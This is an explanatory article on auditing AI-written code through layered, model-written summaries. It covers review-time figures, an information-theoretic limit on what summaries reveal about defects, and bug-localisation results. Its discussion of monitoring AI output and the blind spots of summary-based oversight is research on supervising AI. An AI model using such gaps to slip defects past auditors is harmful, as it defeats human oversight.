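# Auditing AI-written codebases through hierarchical code summaries

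## Layered code summaries and what an audit asks of them

A hierarchical code summary is a tree of plain-language descriptions of a software system, with each level condensing the one below. A language model writes the descriptions, and a person can read them instead of the code or as a guide to it. The argument for giving them to reviewers is that AI agents write code faster than people can read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. A position paper, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), argues that coding agents should supply material that makes their work practical for people to check, such as a short text file on the main steps of a data-processing program, including how it handles missing values.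 Whether anyone can find mistakes in a large system by reading such descriptions depends on what the descriptions leave out.

Programmers divide code into functions, short named pieces that each do one job, such as calculating a refund. A file holds related functions, a directory (or folder) holds files, and a repository holds all of a project's directories and a record of every change. A programmer who wants to change the code usually opens a pull request, a proposed set of edits that colleagues read, comment on, and accept or reject. Most projects have tests, which are small programs that run a piece of the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer.

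### How long reading the code would take

*Natural Language Summarization Enables Multi-Repository Bug Localization by LLMs in Microservice Architectures* (Rafiei Oskooei, Bozoglan and colleagues, 2025) tested a bug-finding method on telecommunications software with about 1.1 million lines in 7,077 files. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective review rate for programmers working alone, who caught more than half of the defects in their code at that pace. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing 1.1 million lines would take one person 5,500 hours, or more than two and a half years of forty-hour weeks without a holiday.

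Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent reported reviewing code for 6 to 10 hours a week, far less than the forty hours of a full-time reviewer. The job would take more than ten years at ten hours a week and more than seventeen at six. These figures are somewhat high because the line count includes blank lines and comments, which are faster to review. However, the code would also change during those years, which would add to the work.

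Faster code review tends to catch fewer defects. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) reported that colleagues inspecting each other's code at an avionics organisation covered about 214 lines an hour and removed 68% of the defects. Developers there who reviewed their own code with help from an automated checking tool covered about 709 lines an hour and removed 14%. These were different kinds of review by different people, so speed alone cannot explain the gap. But Kemerer and Paulk controlled for developers' ability and still found that the review rate significantly affected how many defects people caught.

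### Building the tree

Layered summaries are usually built from the bottom up. A summariser, which is a model that may also have written the code, describes each function after reading it. It then uses the function descriptions to describe each file, the file descriptions to describe each directory, and so on up to the whole codebase.

Suppose an online shop promises a full refund on anything a customer returns up to and including the thirtieth day after delivery. Its code contains this function:

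```python
def refund_due(order, return_date):
    days = (return_date - order.delivery_date).days
    if days < 30:
        return order.price_paid
    return 0
```

The sign `<` means "less than", so a customer who returns a coat on day 30 gets nothing. This is a defect: a place where the code does something other than what its users or owners intend. The intent, meaning what the code appears meant to do, is plain enough from the function's name and the number 30. The behaviour, meaning what the code does when it runs, differs from the intent on one day. A test would catch the mistake only if somebody had thought to try that day. A summariser might describe the shop like this:

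| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Function `refund_due` | Returns the full price paid if fewer than 30 days separate delivery and return; otherwise returns zero. |
| File `refunds.py` | Works out refunds under the 30-day returns policy and sends them to the customer's original payment method. |
| Directory `payments` | Takes card payments, issues refunds and produces invoices. |
| Repository | An online shop with a catalogue, a basket, payments and delivery tracking. |

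A reader who knows the shop's terms can find the defect in the top row of the table, because that description includes "fewer than 30 days". The file description, one level up, leaves this detail out. Every description in the table is true, and the file description is a good one, so the error is an omission. If the summariser had copied the shop's promise from a comment and written that the function refunds returns "up to and including day 30", the error would have been a misstatement, because the code does not do that.

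Some of this loss comes from length alone. The density of a description is its length divided by the length of the code it describes, both measured in tokens, the words or fragments of words that language models read and write. The function description above has a density of roughly 0.4, so it is about two fifths as long as its code. But summarisers tend to write about the same amount whatever the size of the thing they describe. *Agent4cs* (Tang, Sarikayak and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, and the larger ones mostly wrote about 200 words at every level of the tree. If a line of code averages ten tokens, a 200-word description of a repository of 1.1 million lines has a density of about 0.00002.

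Designers also drop detail on purpose. *RepoSummary* (2025), a system that writes documentation for repositories, describes each function's behavior, its internal steps and matters such as performance, but its file summaries only outline each file's purpose. This is sensible for documentation, since someone who opens a file summary usually wants to know whether they have the right file.

### What condensing does to quality

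*Commenting Higher-level Code Unit* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared summarising the parts first with two other ways of describing a large piece of code. One gave the model the full code. The other gave it reduced code, which keeps each function's name, inputs and output type but deletes the body, so only the first line of `refund_due` would remain. GPT-4 and two much smaller models, CodeLlama and CodeGemma, wrote the summaries. Five volunteers with more than three years' experience of software development then rated the summaries from 1 to 5. The summaries covered 200 files and 17 modules (Java packages, roughly equivalent to directories) from ten well-known projects.

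| What the model worked from | Average rating, files | Average rating, modules |
|---|---|---|
| Full code | 4.46 | 2.76 |
| Reduced code | 3.40 | 3.20 |
| Summaries of the parts | 3.33 | 3.51 |

Giving the model the full code was therefore rated best for single files, by more than a point, but worst for modules. This reversal was partly due to the two small models malfunctioning on long inputs, when they sometimes produced strings of closing brackets or Python code with no obvious relation to the module. When Sun and colleagues excluded the seven modules where this had happened, the rating for full code rose to 3.21, still below the 3.51 for summaries of the parts. Ratings for full-code summaries also fell steeply as modules grew. However, the models are old (CodeGemma could take in only about 8,000 tokens), and the raters saw no module of more than ten files. Current models can handle far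 longer inputs, so the ranking for modules may not hold today.

The method that did best on modules in this comparison started with whole files and skipped the functions. It would give an auditor of the online shop a better module description but omit the only row of the table in which the defect was visible.

A model given only reduced code cannot determine whether the refund function contains `<` or `<=`, because that line is missing. Yet the volunteers rated its file summaries slightly higher than those built from descriptions of complete functions, because they were instructed to give top marks to a clear and comprehensive account of the code's core functionality, architecture and design intent. A summary can meet much of that standard without any information about what happens inside a function, so a high rating is weak evidence that the summary would reveal a defect.

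Tang and colleagues built Agent4cs to reduce the information lost as summaries are combined up the folder tree. One model writes a folder's summary, a second picks out keywords from folders further down so that they are kept, and a third criticises the draft. The team tested it on six repositories with 7 to 13 levels of folders and measured how much of each level reached the next. With GPT-5, a folder's summary at the deepest level contained 89% of the distinctive words in the summaries directly beneath it, compared with 72% at the top of the tree. Similarity of meaning between neighbouring levels also fell, from 0.86 to 0.70 (1 means identical), and most of the other models showed the same decline.

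Those figures compare each level with its neighbour, and losses accumulate. If a given detail had an 80% chance of surviving each step, it would have about a one in three chance of surviving five. The small model Qwen3-8B kept 87% of keywords on average against GPT-5's 81%, which Tang and colleagues attribute to its longer summaries, which ran to more than 800 words. But keyword retention can overstate how much detail survives. "Refund" and "30-day" could both reach the top of the tree while the error on day 30 disappeared at the first step, and the Agent4cs evaluation did not test whether a reader could find a defect.

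### Three uses of a summary

How much this matters depends on the reader's goal. Someone new to a system wants to learn how it is organised, and the upper levels suit that purpose well. Sun and colleagues give the example of a module in SkyWalking, a program for monitoring servers. A reader can learn from one sentence that the module periodically evaluates the server's health and provides a way to query it, instead of opening several files and piecing the answer together.

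Bug localisation is the task of finding which file to change in response to a bug report. Suppose a customer writes to the shop, "I sent the coat back on day 30 and got no refund." The programmer follows the word "refund" through the summaries to `payments` and then to `refunds.py`, and opens the code there. The summaries don't mention the error about day 30, but they don't need to, because the customer reported it.

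An auditor has no such letter, because an audit looks for defects that nobody has yet reported. This requires defect detection, which means deciding whether a piece of code contains a defect at all, and a summary has to do much more to support that. "Issues refunds" accurately describes both a shop that pays on day 30 and one that does not, so an auditor who reads it has no reason to choose this directory over any other. Reading more of the tree helps only if the auditor reads low enough. With 200 words on each of 7,077 files, the file level alone comes to about 1.4 million words, or just under 100 hours at 240 words a minute. That saves most of the 5,500 hours, but in the example the file summaries already omit the defect.

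The auditor also needs to know what the code is for. `refund_due` is wrong only because it breaks a promise that the shop made to its customers, possibly in a document outside the repository. Summaries can help here, because the auditor can compare their description of the code's purpose with the promise. Reviewers seem to be moving in this direction too. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Unfortunately, a reviewer working only at that level would not see the error in the refund function.

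### Overseeing more than one can read

In AI safety, scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI output too large or too hard to check directly. Much of the discussion concerns systems that outperform their supervisors, but Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of output to overwhelm human overseers long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. Layered summaries are a candidate method because they reduce how much people have to read and still let them trace a summary back to the original code.

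Layered summarisation predates its use on code. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a model to summarise short sections of a novel, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge the output quickly without having read the book, and the team estimated that using people who had read it would have cost more than fifty times as much per judgement. The team found that the summaries contained important events but "often leave out important details". Such omissions are more serious in a code audit than in a summary of a novel, because the missing detail may be the one the auditor is looking for.

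Wu and colleagues pointed out that the tree also lets a reader who doubts an isolated fact in a summary trace it back to the page it came from. The equivalent for software is drill-down, which means opening the underlying code at a place the summary points to. Some systems build this in. *HCAG* (Wu and Deng, 2026), for example, describes a tree designed to help models write new programs, in which every entry keeps a pointer to the code beneath it. A reader who has only the shop's file descriptions cannot find the refund defect, however careful they are, whereas a reader who can drill down could find it in a minute, given a reason to open `refunds.py`.

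*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic staff used summaries of summaries to look for misuse of an AI system that operates computers. A reviewer first read the overall summary of a user's activity. If it suggested a violation, the reviewer read the original exchanges that the summary cited, plus a random sample of others. This drill-down began with a summary that already looked suspicious, but the description of the `payments` directory does not. An auditor who has 100 hours and reads 200 lines an hour can read 20,000 of the system's 1.1 million lines, less than 2%, and has little besides the descriptions to help choose which ones.

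## What a reader of summaries cannot know, in theory

Suppose a second online shop runs the same code as the first, except that its `refund_due` function has `<=` where the first has `<`, so it pays on day 30 as promised. The summariser gives both shops the same description of `refunds.py`, which mentions the 30-day returns policy but not how the code counts the days. An auditor who sees only that description has to give both shops the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. A more experienced auditor or a more capable model would have the same problem.

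Let c₀ be the correct program, c₁ the defective one, and S(c) the summary that the summariser produces for a program c. A reader is a rule r that turns a summary into a verdict, "sound" or "defective". If S(c₀) = S(c₁), then r(S(c₀)) = r(S(c₁)) for every r, so the reader is right half the time when the two programs are equally likely. Guessing at random doesn't improve on this, because a reader who answers "defective" with probability q is right with probability ½(1 − q) + ½q = ½.

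*No Silver Bullet*, a well-known essay on software engineering, makes a looser form of this point. It argues that complexity is an essential property of software, so descriptions that leave out a program's complexity "often abstract away its essence". The same-summary argument is harder to dispute, but it covers only summaries that match exactly. Real summarisers vary their wording between runs and sometimes include the detail that matters. Information theory, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, covers these intermediate cases.

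### From defect to code to summary

Let D be 1 if a file contains a defect and 0 if not, let C be the file's code, and let S be its summary. If the summariser works from the code alone, the three form a chain, D → C → S, in which the defect can affect the summary only through the code.

The mutual information I(D; S) is the average amount by which reading S reduces uncertainty about D. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If one file in ten is defective, the uncertainty about any one file is about 0.47 bits. The data-processing inequality sets a ceiling on what the summary can contribute:

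I(D; S) ≤ I(D; C)

A summary of the code can never be more informative about the defect than the code itself. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, gives a short proof. What a reader learns from two sources together equals what the first teaches plus whatever the second adds, and the order makes no difference to the total. Therefore

I(D; S) + I(D; C | S) = I(D; C) + I(D; S | C)

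where the vertical bar means "for someone who already has". The last term is zero, because a summary made from the code adds nothing for someone who has the code. None of the other terms can be negative, so the inequality follows. The equation also gives the size of the loss: the summary falls short of the code by I(D; C | S), which is exactly what a reader would gain by opening the code afterwards.

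Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) explain in *Information Theory* that the two sides are equal, and the loss is therefore zero, when the summary is a "sufficient statistic", meaning that someone who has it can ignore the original for the question at hand. For the question about day 30, a description of `refund_due` that includes "fewer than 30 days" is sufficient, even though it omits the variable names. The limit also depends on whether the summariser has another source. A summariser that has read the shop's terms of sale can write things that nobody could learn from the code, and the limit becomes what the code and the terms reveal together.

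A more serious complication is that mutual information takes no account of the effort needed to extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encryption. By the classical measure, an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decipher it, but a person learns almost nothing from the first and a great deal from the second. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to V, the set of prediction methods that the reader can actually use:

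I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

X is what the reader sees, and Y is what the reader wants to predict. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average penalty for wrong or unsure predictions that any method in V can achieve without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. Processing X can increase the difference between the two, as decryption does. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) starts from the same objection, that the classical measures assume observers with unlimited computing power.

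Nobody has time to read all of a large system, so a good summary may give an auditor more usable information than the code would. But a summary that comes out the same for sound and defective code gives no usable information about the defect. Such a summary is statistically independent of the defect, and Xu and colleagues show that usable information is zero whenever two variables are independent.

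### The best possible reader

The next step is to put a number on how well anyone could do. Let P₀ be the probabilities of the various summaries that the summariser might write for the correct program, and P₁ the same for the defective one. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P₀, P₁) = ½ Σ |P₀(s) − P₁(s)|

where the sum runs over every possible summary s. It is 0 when both programs produce each summary equally often and 1 when they never produce the same one. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that for any reader, the chance of condemning the correct program plus the chance of passing the defective one is at least 1 − TV. If the two programs are equally likely, the overall chance of error is half that sum, so

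best possible accuracy = ½(1 + TV)

Here are some invented probabilities for the refund file:

| What the description contains | Correct shop | Defective shop |
|---|---|---|
| "under the 30-day returns policy" | 80% | 80% |
| "up to and including day 30" | 20% | 10% |
| "if fewer than 30 days have passed" | 0% | 10% |

The distance is ½(0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which limits the best reader to 55% accuracy. The middle row includes a misstatement, because the defective shop does not pay on day 30. If the summariser always wrote "fewer than 30 days" in those cases instead, the distance would double to 0.2 and the limit would rise to 60%. In both versions, the limit is low mainly because 80% of runs omit the detail. How often real summarisers omit or misstate such details has to be measured by experiment. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) does this by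 deliberately changing the code.

The bound overstates what most readers can do, because it assumes they know both sets of probabilities exactly. A better reader can get closer to the bound, but raising it requires a better summariser. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with documents in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*. One model summarised a long text, and a second answered questions using only the summary. On questions about fictional patients' medical records, enlarging the summariser from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size) improved accuracy by 60%. Enlarging the reader from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by at most 12%. Part of the difference is probably because a model with 1 billion parameters is a poor summariser, while one with 70 billion is already a capable reader.

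He and colleagues also sorted the summariser's errors. In 30.4% of them the summary omitted details needed for the answer, in 33.3% it contained no answer, and in 36.3% it contained a wrong one. These summarisers had the advantage of seeing the question first, whereas a summariser preparing for an audit must write before anyone knows which details the auditor will ask about.

### Adding layers

Each added layer of summaries is another round of processing, and Polyanskiy and Wu prove that processing never increases the total variation distance between two distributions. If the file descriptions come only from the function descriptions, and the directory descriptions only from the file descriptions, an auditor can do no better by reading a higher level than by reading a lower one.

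A simple model of the loss is an erasure channel, which passes a message on intact with a fixed probability and otherwise deletes it. Suppose again that each layer independently keeps the trace of a defect with probability 0.8, and that a surviving trace proves the defect exists. The distance is then multiplied by 0.8 at each layer.

| What the auditor reads | Chance that the trace survives | Best possible accuracy |
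|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | 100% |
| Function descriptions | 0.8 | 90% |
| File descriptions | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 82% |
| Directory descriptions | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 | 76% |

The theory does not require any loss, since a layer that copied its input would keep everything. It is also not very realistic to assume that a detail's survival at each layer is independent, because a detail striking enough to survive one round of condensing is probably more likely than average to survive the next. But if a design drops all internal detail at the file level, that detail has almost no chance of surviving the step, and higher layers cannot restore it unless the summariser goes back to the code.

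Higher levels do have one advantage, which is that they can make information more usable. Some defects come from how two functions fit together, for example when one counts the 30 days from delivery and another counts them from dispatch. An auditor might miss this mismatch when the two function descriptions are several pages apart, but notice it in a file description that puts them side by side. The file description can show the mismatch only if both function descriptions included the starting date.

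### A thousand files

Accuracy on two equally likely programs is a convenient measure, but an auditor faces many files, most of them sound. Suppose a system has 1,000 files, 100 of which contain one defect each, and the summaries reveal half of the defects and never raise a false alarm.

Suppose an auditor reads summaries of 1,000 files, opens the 50 files whose summaries look wrong, and finds 50 defects. The other 950 summaries look clean, but 50 of those files (5.3%) are defective. If nothing in the clean summaries hints at which ones, the auditor can only choose at random. An auditor who opens 95 of the 950 files will find 5 defects on average.

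That makes 55 defects found in 145 opened files. Opening 145 files at random would have found 14 or 15, so the summaries almost quadruple the yield. They are well worth having for a team that wants to fix as many defects as it can in a week, but a team that has to vouch for the whole system is in a much worse position, because 45 defects remain. Finding 90% of the defects hidden in the 950 clean-looking files would mean opening about 855 of those files, which is most of the work the summaries were supposed to save.

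Overall accuracy overstates how much the summaries reveal. An auditor who trusted them would give the right verdict on 950 of the 1,000 files, or 95%, despite missing half of the defects. Calling every file sound without reading anything would score 90%. The summaries remove about 0.19 of the original 0.47 bits of uncertainty per file, and reading the code could remove the remaining 0.28.

### Why the compression ratio does not settle it

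Much of what a summary discards has no bearing on defects, so a summary one hundredth as long as the code need not have lost 99% of the evidence. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) measured how much of the code that models read is formatting. For Claude 3.7, line breaks made up 14.6% of the tokens on average across the programming languages tested, and indentation another 7.9%. In languages such as Java, removing most of this formatting would not change what a program does.

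Wordiness accounts for more. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) had a model rewrite its own solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible. A typical solution became 3.6 times shorter, shrinking from about 2,100 characters to 590. To estimate how much information was left, the paper compressed both versions with a language model, which needs very little space for phrases it can predict. The compressed size fell by only about 40% (the typical figures in the paper imply a fall nearer to half). Code may contain less padding than these mathematics solutions.

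A longer summary can even be less informative than a shorter one. In experiments by He and colleagues, a summariser with 7 billion parameters wrote summaries up to 4.6 times shorter than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, and answers based on them were 1.6 times as accurate. The one-word summary "defective" would have a density close to zero but give the auditor all the information about D, while a long paraphrase that repeated a mistaken comment would give none.

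Still, a summary that must reveal any possible defect can only be so short. Suppose the telecommunications system of 1.1 million lines contains one `<` or `<=` comparison in every 100 lines, 11,000 in all. Recording which sign appears in each place takes 11,000 bits, one per comparison. Two hundred words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold at most about 3,100 bits, so no repository summary of that length could record them all. For single files, *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that denser descriptions generally let a model rebuild more of the original behaviour.

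A summariser could get around this limit by listing only the wrong comparisons, but it would have to know already which ones they are. If only 1% of the 11,000 comparisons are wrong, the list needs about 890 bits, which would in principle fit into the 200 words.

### Opening the code

An auditor who doubts a summary can read the code, and the bound no longer applies to any file they open. In the equation for mutual information, the term I(D; C | S) is the information about D that the code adds for someone who has read the summary. But the auditor gains this information only from the files they open, and they choose those files largely on the basis of the summaries.

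Suppose two versions of a repository have identical summaries and differ in only one file, which is sound in one version and defective in the other. An auditor who starts from the summaries opens the same file first in both cases. Unless that is the file that differs, the auditor sees the same code and so opens the same file second, and so on. If time runs out before the auditor reaches the file that differs, the evidence is identical in both cases, and so is the verdict. The same-summary argument therefore applies to every file the auditor doesn't open.

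An auditor can find defects that the summaries don't reveal by choosing some files for reasons that don't depend on the summaries. Failed tests, complaints and the history of changes may point to a file whose summary looks harmless. A random sample, like the one Anthropic's staff read, also works, but only in proportion to its size. An auditor with time to read 2% of the code has a 2% chance of reading any particular faulty line. The summaries can still show which files handle money or passwords. Reading those first may not uncover more defects, but the ones it uncovers are likely to matter more.

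Some summaries do better because the summariser spots the problem and reports it: "Refunds stop at day 29, although the returns policy promises 30 days." This moves the total variation distance close to 1, and the auditor will certainly open the file. But the auditor is then relying on the summariser to detect defects. Drilling down exposes its false alarms but not the defects it missed. Suppose that in the system of 1,000 files the summariser also raised false alarms on 90 sound files. The auditor would open 140 files instead of 50 and dismiss the 90 after reading the code. The 50 defects that the summariser had missed would remain in the other 860 files, which the auditor would have no reason to open.

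If the description includes "fewer than 30 days" without comment, an auditor who knows what the shop promised can see the conflict, using information the summariser may not have had. The auditor still depends on the summariser to have kept that phrase, out of all the details it could have kept, with nothing to indicate that it mattered.

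## Finding reported bugs through summaries: systems and results

A bug report already describes the problem, so summaries only have to lead a searcher to the right file. Several research teams have built systems that search summaries this way, and the better ones usually find a file that needs changing.

### From matching words to reading summaries

Researchers usually treat bug localisation as a search problem. The bug report is the query, the source files are the documents, and a program ranks the files by how likely they are to need a change. *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (Asad, Yasir and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods. The oldest, the vector space model, compares the words in the report with the words in each file and gives rare words more weight. BugLocator also favours long files, which tend to have more bugs, and files that developers changed to fix similar bugs in the past.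 GenLoc, the newest, has a language model inspect likely files and look for others. On the same reports from six Java projects, the vector space model ranked a correct file first 3.5% of the time, BugLocator 23.4% and GenLoc 40.6%.

BM25 is a word-matching formula that researchers still use as a standard baseline. Tawosi, Alamir and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RAG on Large Codebases Using Code Summarization*, give a version equivalent to this:

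score = Σ log[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)] × (k₁ + 1)f / (k₁(1 − b + bL/A) + f)

The sum runs over the words in the bug report. N is the number of files, n is the number of files that contain the word, and f is the number of times the word occurs in the file being scored. L is that file's length and A is the average file length. The constants k₁ and b default to 1.5 and 0.75.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 files, of which 10 contain "refund" and 300 contain "customer". The first factor is about 4.5 for "refund" and 0.8 for "customer", so the rarer word counts for much more. In a file of average length, the second factor is 1 for a single mention and 1.9 for five mentions, and it never exceeds 2.5. For a single mention in a file four times the average length, it is only 0.43. A short summary that keeps the relevant words can therefore outscore the long file it describes.

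BM25 finds nothing if the customer writes "money back" and the code has only "refund". Embedding models reduce this problem by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A large language model can go further by reading the report alongside file descriptions and choosing the files that seem relevant. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues argue that summaries suit such models because the report and the summaries are both in ordinary language.

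### Scoring a ranked list

Suppose a search program returns three files for each of three bug reports about the shop:

| Bug report | Files the developers changed | Files returned, in order |
|---|---|---|
| No refund on day 30 | `refunds.py` | `orders.py`, `refunds.py`, `cards.py` |
| Wrong tax on an invoice | `invoices.py`, `tax.py` | `invoices.py`, `orders.py`, `basket.py` |
| Password email never arrives | `email.py` | `login.py`, `users.py`, `sessions.py` |

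Hit@k is the share of reports for which at least one correct file appears among the first k. Some papers call this Pass@k or Accuracy@k. Here Hit@3 is 2/3, or 0.67. Recall@k is the share of a report's correct files that appear among the first k, averaged over all reports, so Recall@3 is (1 + ½ + 0)/3 = 0.5. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct file, counting a list with no correct file as zero. Here MRR is (½ + 1 + 0)/3, which is also 0.5.

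Hit@k is the most lenient of these. It counts the invoice report as a full success even though the list omits `tax.py`. *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (2026) treats recovering the exact set of changed files as a stricter target, and warns that a benchmark's design can change the conclusions people draw from it. One correct file may be enough for a developer who only needs somewhere to start. Asad and colleagues cite a survey in which 83% of practitioners considered a bug located if the right file was in the top five.

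### Meta-RAG: shortlisting files, then functions

Tawosi and colleagues at JPMorgan built Meta-RAG to find where a codebase needs fixing without first reading the code. The name refers to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches relevant material and adds it to a model's prompt. Meta-RAG fetches descriptions of code instead of the code itself.

The system first has a model write a summary file for every code file. The summary begins with a short description of the whole file, then describes each class (a bundle of related functions and data) and each function in the order they appear in the code. Each function's entry also keeps the function's name and its signature, which lists its inputs.

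A program then converts both the code and the summary into syntax trees, which record the files, classes and functions and how they nest. It compares the two trees to make sure that every function has a description in the right place, and corrects any mismatch, but it does not check whether the descriptions are true. The system stores each description beside the code it describes, so readers can easily drill down from the summary to the code. When a programmer changes one function, the summariser has to rewrite only that function's entry.

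The search has two rounds. In the first, the model reads the bug report and a one-line summary of each file, and shortlists the relevant files. In the second, it reads the full summaries of those files and lists functions and classes to read for context, change or create. Only those it proposes to change count towards the score.

Even the summaries can be too long for a model to read at once. One version of SymPy, a symbolic mathematics program, had about 6.4 million tokens of code. Summarising reduced its size by 88.7%, which would still leave about 700,000 tokens, and GPT-4o, the model in these experiments, can take in only 128,000. The average reduction across 12 repositories was 79.8%, a density of about 0.2. Reductions ranged from 61% for Django, a framework for building websites, to 91.4% for Requests, a small library for fetching web pages.

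Tawosi and colleagues tested Meta-RAG on SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real tasks from those 12 Python projects. Each task comes with the report that prompted it and the change the developers made. Meta-RAG identified the correct files in 84.67% of tasks and the correct functions in 53.0%.

| Method | Correct files | Correct functions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 33.7% | 13.0% |
| BM25-Plus choosing 50,000 tokens of code for GPT-4o to read | 60.0% | 25.3% |
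| Best of six other systems using GPT-4o | 71.7% | 39.3% |
| Meta-RAG | 84.7% | 53.0% |

BM25-Plus is a variant of BM25 that penalises long files less. Giving GPT-4o 80,000 tokens of code instead of 50,000 slightly lowered its accuracy on files, to 57.7%. Tawosi and colleagues attribute the drop to models paying less attention to each part of a long prompt.

The comparison with the six other systems may overstate Meta-RAG's advantage. Those systems were trying to repair the bugs, while Meta-RAG only had to name the places to change. Tawosi and colleagues inferred the other systems' locations from outputs submitted to a public leaderboard. The experiment also lacks a version of Meta-RAG that runs the same two-round search without summaries, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the summaries. *IssueExec* (2026) describes another method that gets good results with GPT-4o by going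 from the bug report to related tests, and then from the tests to the code. Its recall on SWE-bench Lite was 70.07% when only its first choice of file was counted.

Meta-RAG chose the wrong functions in more than a third of the tasks where it had the right files. Knowing a file's purpose is often enough to connect it with a bug report, but choosing between two functions that both handle refunds may require knowing how each one works.

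### DNext: 46 repositories and 87 bug tickets

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues worked on a harder search problem. DNext, the 1.1-million-line telecommunications system, consists of 46 repositories. Each holds a microservice, a small program that does one job and exchanges messages with the others. A search therefore has to find the right repository before the right file.

The team first had a model write an overall summary of each repository from its file list, code and documents, including text extracted from diagrams. The model then used this summary, which the team calls the "seed context", and each file's code to summarize the file and explain its part in the larger system. Finally, it combined the file summaries into directory summaries. Building the whole collection with GPT-4.1-mini cost about $80.

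According to the team, summaries written with the seed context explain a file's role and purpose instead of its low-level workings. This helps match a complaint to a file, but it probably also makes the summary less likely to mention a detail such as the `<` in `refund_due`.

The search goes down the tree in three steps, and GPT-4.1 makes the choice at each:

1. Routing: compare the bug report with the 46 repository summaries and rank the likeliest repositories.
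2. Directory filtering: compare the report with the directory summaries in each of those repositories and keep the most relevant directories.
3. File ranking: read the summaries of the files in those directories and rank the files.

The test used 87 real bug tickets, and developers had changed an average of 7.2 files to resolve each one. The summary-based search ranked the right repository in its top three for 93% of tickets, compared with 91% for Cursor and 82% for GitHub Copilot, two commercial coding assistants. The lead over Cursor is about two tickets. Both assistants had a higher mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which rewards placing the right repository near the top of the list. Cursor scored 0.72 and Copilot 0.77, against 0.67 for the summaries.

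The summaries had a clearer advantage in finding files:

| Method | Pass@10 | Recall@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder (embeddings of code) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Cursor | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| GraphCodeBERT (embeddings of code) | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Summaries without directory filtering | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Summaries with directory filtering | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

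A Pass@10 of 0.82 means that the summary search found at least one correct file for about 71 of the 87 tickets. Copilot did so for about 53, even though the team had opened the target repository for it. But the summary search's Recall@10 was only 0.49, no better than Cursor's. It missed about half of the correct files, even though no ticket involved more than ten files and a list of ten could have included them all.

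The version without directory filtering gave the model every file summary in the chosen repository at once. Pass@10 fell to 0.67 and MRR fell by more than half, even though the prompts were 44% longer. Filtering by directory therefore improved the results, at least with GPT-4.1. But the experiment doesn't show that narrowing the search requires prose. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Bug Localization and Issue Fixing*, also narrowed the search from files to functions to individual statements, using folder listings, records of which functions call which, and related lines of code. Their system outperformed the other methods they tested on SWE-bench Lite at all three levels.

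Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues describe one ticket where the system accepted orders for services that didn't exist in the catalogue, because no code checked for them. One of the commercial assistants returned general files about service orders. The summary search returned the files where the check belonged, including one named `ServiceSpecificationExistenceValidatorHelper.java`. The team credits this to reasoning about how parts of the system should interact. That may be right, but the file's name closely describes the missing check, and the model's prompts included file names as well as the summaries. The model also had the bug report, which specified the missing check.

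The team also claims that the path from repository to directory to file makes the search transparent. This is an advantage over a system that returns only a list of files, because a developer can see whether a failed search chose the wrong repository, discarded the right directory or misjudged a file, and can restart it from that point. The developer can also read the descriptions the model was given at each step. But the path doesn't show whether those descriptions are accurate, and the team did not test whether developers who saw the path caught more of the search's mistakes.

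The team rebuilds the summaries after each major release, not after every code change. The team explains that the summaries describe the purpose and role of files, so changes in how the code works rarely make them out of date. Rebuilding less often keeps the cost down and does little harm to a search for reported bugs. It also means that someone could introduce a bug, such as writing `<` instead of `<=`, without making any summary look wrong.

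### The same bugs, described five ways

Neither experiment shows what summaries add to file names or to the code itself. Caumartin, Chen and Costa (2026), in *Retrieval-Oriented Code Representations in Agentic Bug Localization*, tested this directly by running the same searches on five representations of each file:

- its path, meaning its name and the folders that contain it
- a "role-aware" summary of its main classes and functions and its responsibilities in the repository
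- a longer technical summary that also covers matters such as error handling and dependencies
- five invented bug reports that might plausibly apply to it
- the raw code

GPT-OSS 20B, a medium-sized open model, wrote the summaries and the invented reports. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 Python tasks checked by experts, and from Long Code Arena, which has 150 tasks in Python, Java and Kotlin. These are some of the Hit@5 scores for BM25 and three embedding models:

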